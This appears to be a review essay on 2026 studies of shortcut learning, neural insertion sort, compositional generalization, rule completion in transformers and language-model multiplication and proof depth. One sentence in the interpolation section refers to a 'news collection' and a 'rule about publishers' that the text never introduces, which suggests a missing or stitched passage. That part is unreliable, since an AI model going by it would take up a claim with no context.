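Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) found, in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, that a network can still learn shortcuts when it is trained on the steps of an algorithm as well as on its answers. Insertion sort takes the numbers in a list one at a time and moves each to the left until it reaches its place. In the list 2, 4, 6, 3, for example, it swaps 3 with 6, then with 4, and stops at 2.

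Mylonas and Spyropoulos began with a standard network from CLRS, a benchmark in which networks learn to imitate classic algorithms. The network's training loss covers both the final order and the intermediate states. The error in the final order fell quickly, but the error in the intermediate states hardly fell. They then read out the network's answer after every step, as if each were the last. On lists of 16 numbers, the reference algorithm finished after 14 or 15 steps. By step 4, the network's internal values already gave the correct order for 32 of 64 lists.

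The researchers call this "rush-to-output" behaviour and treat it as a shortcut. It is good evidence that the network was not following insertion sort, but it doesn't prove that the network's method would fail on longer lists, because a faster way of sorting could also be correct at every length.

The replacement network leaves much less room for other methods. It places the numbers in a chain and can swap only neighbours. Between steps, each position keeps only its number and one of six roles, such as "the number now moving left", so the network cannot pass a partial answer to the next step in any other form. It also receives the result of every comparison between neighbours, so it doesn't have to learn how to compare. An extra node collects information from the whole chain and learns to recognise when the current insertion is complete.

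After training only on lists of 16 numbers, this network sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers. That requires extremely reliable steps, because sorting a random list of 128 numbers takes about 4,000 swaps. If each swap had a 0.1% chance of going wrong, the network would sort fewer than 2% of these lists correctly.

When the researchers stopped training the extra node to recognise a completed insertion, the network sorted no lists, even at length 16, although the information was still available to it and the chain and roles were unchanged. Restricting the network was therefore not enough. It also needed direct training on the one decision that depends on the whole list. Because so much of insertion sort was built in by hand, the result is better evidence about how to enforce a known algorithm than about whether a network would learn one without that help.

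### New combinations of familiar functions

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that a network can pass a test on new combinations of known parts without combining the parts, even though it cannot have stored the answers.

In the main task, a small transformer receives six letters and a sequence of functions to apply to them, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels or picking the most frequent letter. The test uses sequences of functions that did not appear in training. Direct networks learn only from the final answers, while step-by-step networks also learn to write the result after each function.

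Direct networks got between 70% and 100% of the answers right on new sequences in some experiments and almost none in others. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the new sequences compute functions the network has already learned. For example, sorting the letters and then picking the most frequent one gives the same result as picking it first and then sorting, because a single letter is already in order. A network that has learned one of these sequences can answer the other by computing the same function.

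The researchers varied the share of test sequences that had such an equivalent in training. When no test sequence had one, the direct networks were almost always wrong. When every test sequence had one, their accuracy rose to between 70% and 80%. Partial matches also helped. When the researchers counted two sequences as equivalent only if they agreed on at least 95% of inputs, accuracy on the functions counted as new was 84%, because many of them still overlapped with familiar ones.

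In another experiment, each function was a random lookup table, so no two sequences did the same thing. Direct networks scored zero on new sequences, even those with only two functions. Step-by-step networks were nearly perfect on new sequences of up to six functions if training had used sequences of the same length.

That success is real evidence that the networks combined parts, but it had limits that a test on randomly chosen new sequences would not reveal. Step-by-step networks did worse when functions appeared at positions where they had been rare in training. These networks also did well only when the number of functions was close to the number used in training.

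The effect of familiar functions also appeared when Pruthi and colleagues trained a larger model, Llama3-8B, further on predicting the output of short programs. Its accuracy on test programs rose substantially if the training data included different programs that did the same job, and only slightly otherwise. Replacing the programs' names with random text did not change this pattern, so the model was not simply linking names to answers.

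### A rule with one case missing

Some researchers argue that transformers can only interpolate, meaning they answer a new question based on its similarity to training examples. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tested this claim on a task where similarity provably gives the wrong answer.

The task uses a row of 101 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns. Gray hid the result for one pattern by ignoring the network's errors wherever that pattern occurred. Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, which gives 1. The closest patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0, so a method that relies on similarity predicts 0. Gray proved that several standard methods, including nearest neighbours and decision trees, fail in this way whichever pattern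 is missing.

The training data still contain indirect evidence about the missing result. The network predicts four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next step. A wrong value for the hidden pattern makes nearby cells wrong one step later, where errors can count towards the loss.

Two-layer transformers recovered the missing result in 8 of 80 short training runs. For the patterns that had failed at first, longer training succeeded in 47 of 60 runs. A more complex rule, which looks at five cells, was easier to complete. With 8 of its 32 patterns hidden, all ten runs succeeded, with an average accuracy of 96.7% on the hidden patterns. That left 24 visible patterns to learn from, compared with seven for the simpler rule. When the network predicted only one step at a time, it lost the indirect evidence and its accuracy fell to 63%, about the same as always giving the most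 common answer.

Gray's other task combined two operations on whole numbers and left one of the 49 possible pairs out of training at a time. On the four missing pairs that Gray examined in detail, transformers that wrote out intermediate steps had average accuracies from 28% to 73%, while methods based on similarity reached at most 18%. Without the written steps, the transformers' accuracy fell to between 6% and 33%.

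These results refute the claim that transformers can only interpolate. They are consistent with the evidence on shortcuts, because the training data in the cell task were enough to determine the missing result. Gray confirmed this by solving the equations that link two successive steps. An incorrect rule therefore raised the training loss, though only indirectly. In the news collection, no training example contradicted the rule about publishers.

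### *Faith and Fate* and what has changed since

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues argued that language models solve multi-step problems by matching parts of them to calculations seen in training. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and almost none of the largest multiplications tested. After the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, it was nearly perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when it had learned to write out the steps. Partial calculations from the problems it solved had also appeared more often in its training data than those from the problems it got wrong.

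Dziri and colleagues added a theoretical argument about how errors build up. Let ε be the chance that a correct calculation goes wrong at the next step, and c the chance that a wrong one gets back on track. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

With ε = 1% and no recovery, a 100-step calculation is correct about 37% of the time, and much longer ones almost never are. The paper assumed that c is very small because recovery would happen only by luck, but a model that checks its work can have a much larger c. If it repairs a mistake with probability 20% at each step, sₙ settles at c/(c + ε), about 95%, however long the calculation is. The argument therefore applies only to models that cannot correct their mistakes.

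The multiplication results are now out of date. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got 35 out of 35 on *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test with products of up to nine digits by nine digits. No model had solved the hardest of these products in May 2025. Much of the progress comes from written reasoning. On the multiplication problems in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 scored 97.8% with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning.

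Models have also improved at multiplying without written steps, though not as much. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications this way, but five-digit ones are still too hard for leading models. Larger models may also rely less on memory and more on a procedure. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) found that when larger Qwen2.5 models were wrong, their answers were more often off by an exact multiple of ten, as they would be after a slip in long multiplication.

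Direct multiplication is hard to learn because each middle digit depends on many parts of the input. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on four digit products and the carry from the columns to the right. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that networks trained in the standard way don't learn these distant connections. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, networks with 2 to 12 layers stayed below 1% accuracy on such products.

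The make-up of the training data can change this outcome. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a model was first trained on multiplications, only 10% or 25% of which included the written steps, and its accuracy stayed close to zero. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100%.

Logic puzzles, another of the tasks in *Faith and Fate*, remain difficult for small models. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Qwen3-4B on puzzles in which a list of clues determines who owns which pet, drives which car and so on. Both versions solved about 98% of the smallest puzzles, but only 0% and 6% of the largest standard ones. A limit of 4,096 output tokens probably contributed to the low scores. The version that scored 0% got about half of the largest puzzles right when it only had to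 translate the clues for an exact solver. Much of its difficulty was therefore in searching for the solution, not in understanding the clues.

Stronger models also have limits on long proofs. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) asked eight reasoning models whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. Half of the statements were provable, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-5.5 was highly accurate on proofs up to 16 steps deep, but its accuracy fell to 67% at 20 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 was close to 50% at 22 steps, and most of the other models were close to 50% beyond 10 steps. Newer models have since come out, so these limits may have changed.

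Deeper proofs in this test also come with longer texts, up to about 62,000 tokens. To separate the effects of depth and length, the researchers asked four open models questions of different depth about the same texts. Average accuracy fell from 86% for statements given directly as facts to 68% for 10-step proofs. The models also did worse on longer texts at the same depth, so both length and depth contributed.

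Most models answered "unprovable" more often as the proofs got deeper. At 22 steps, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave that answer for 97 of the 100 provable statements and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, so it was right 47% of the time. If nine out of ten statements in the test had been unprovable, answering the same way would have made it right 82% of the time.
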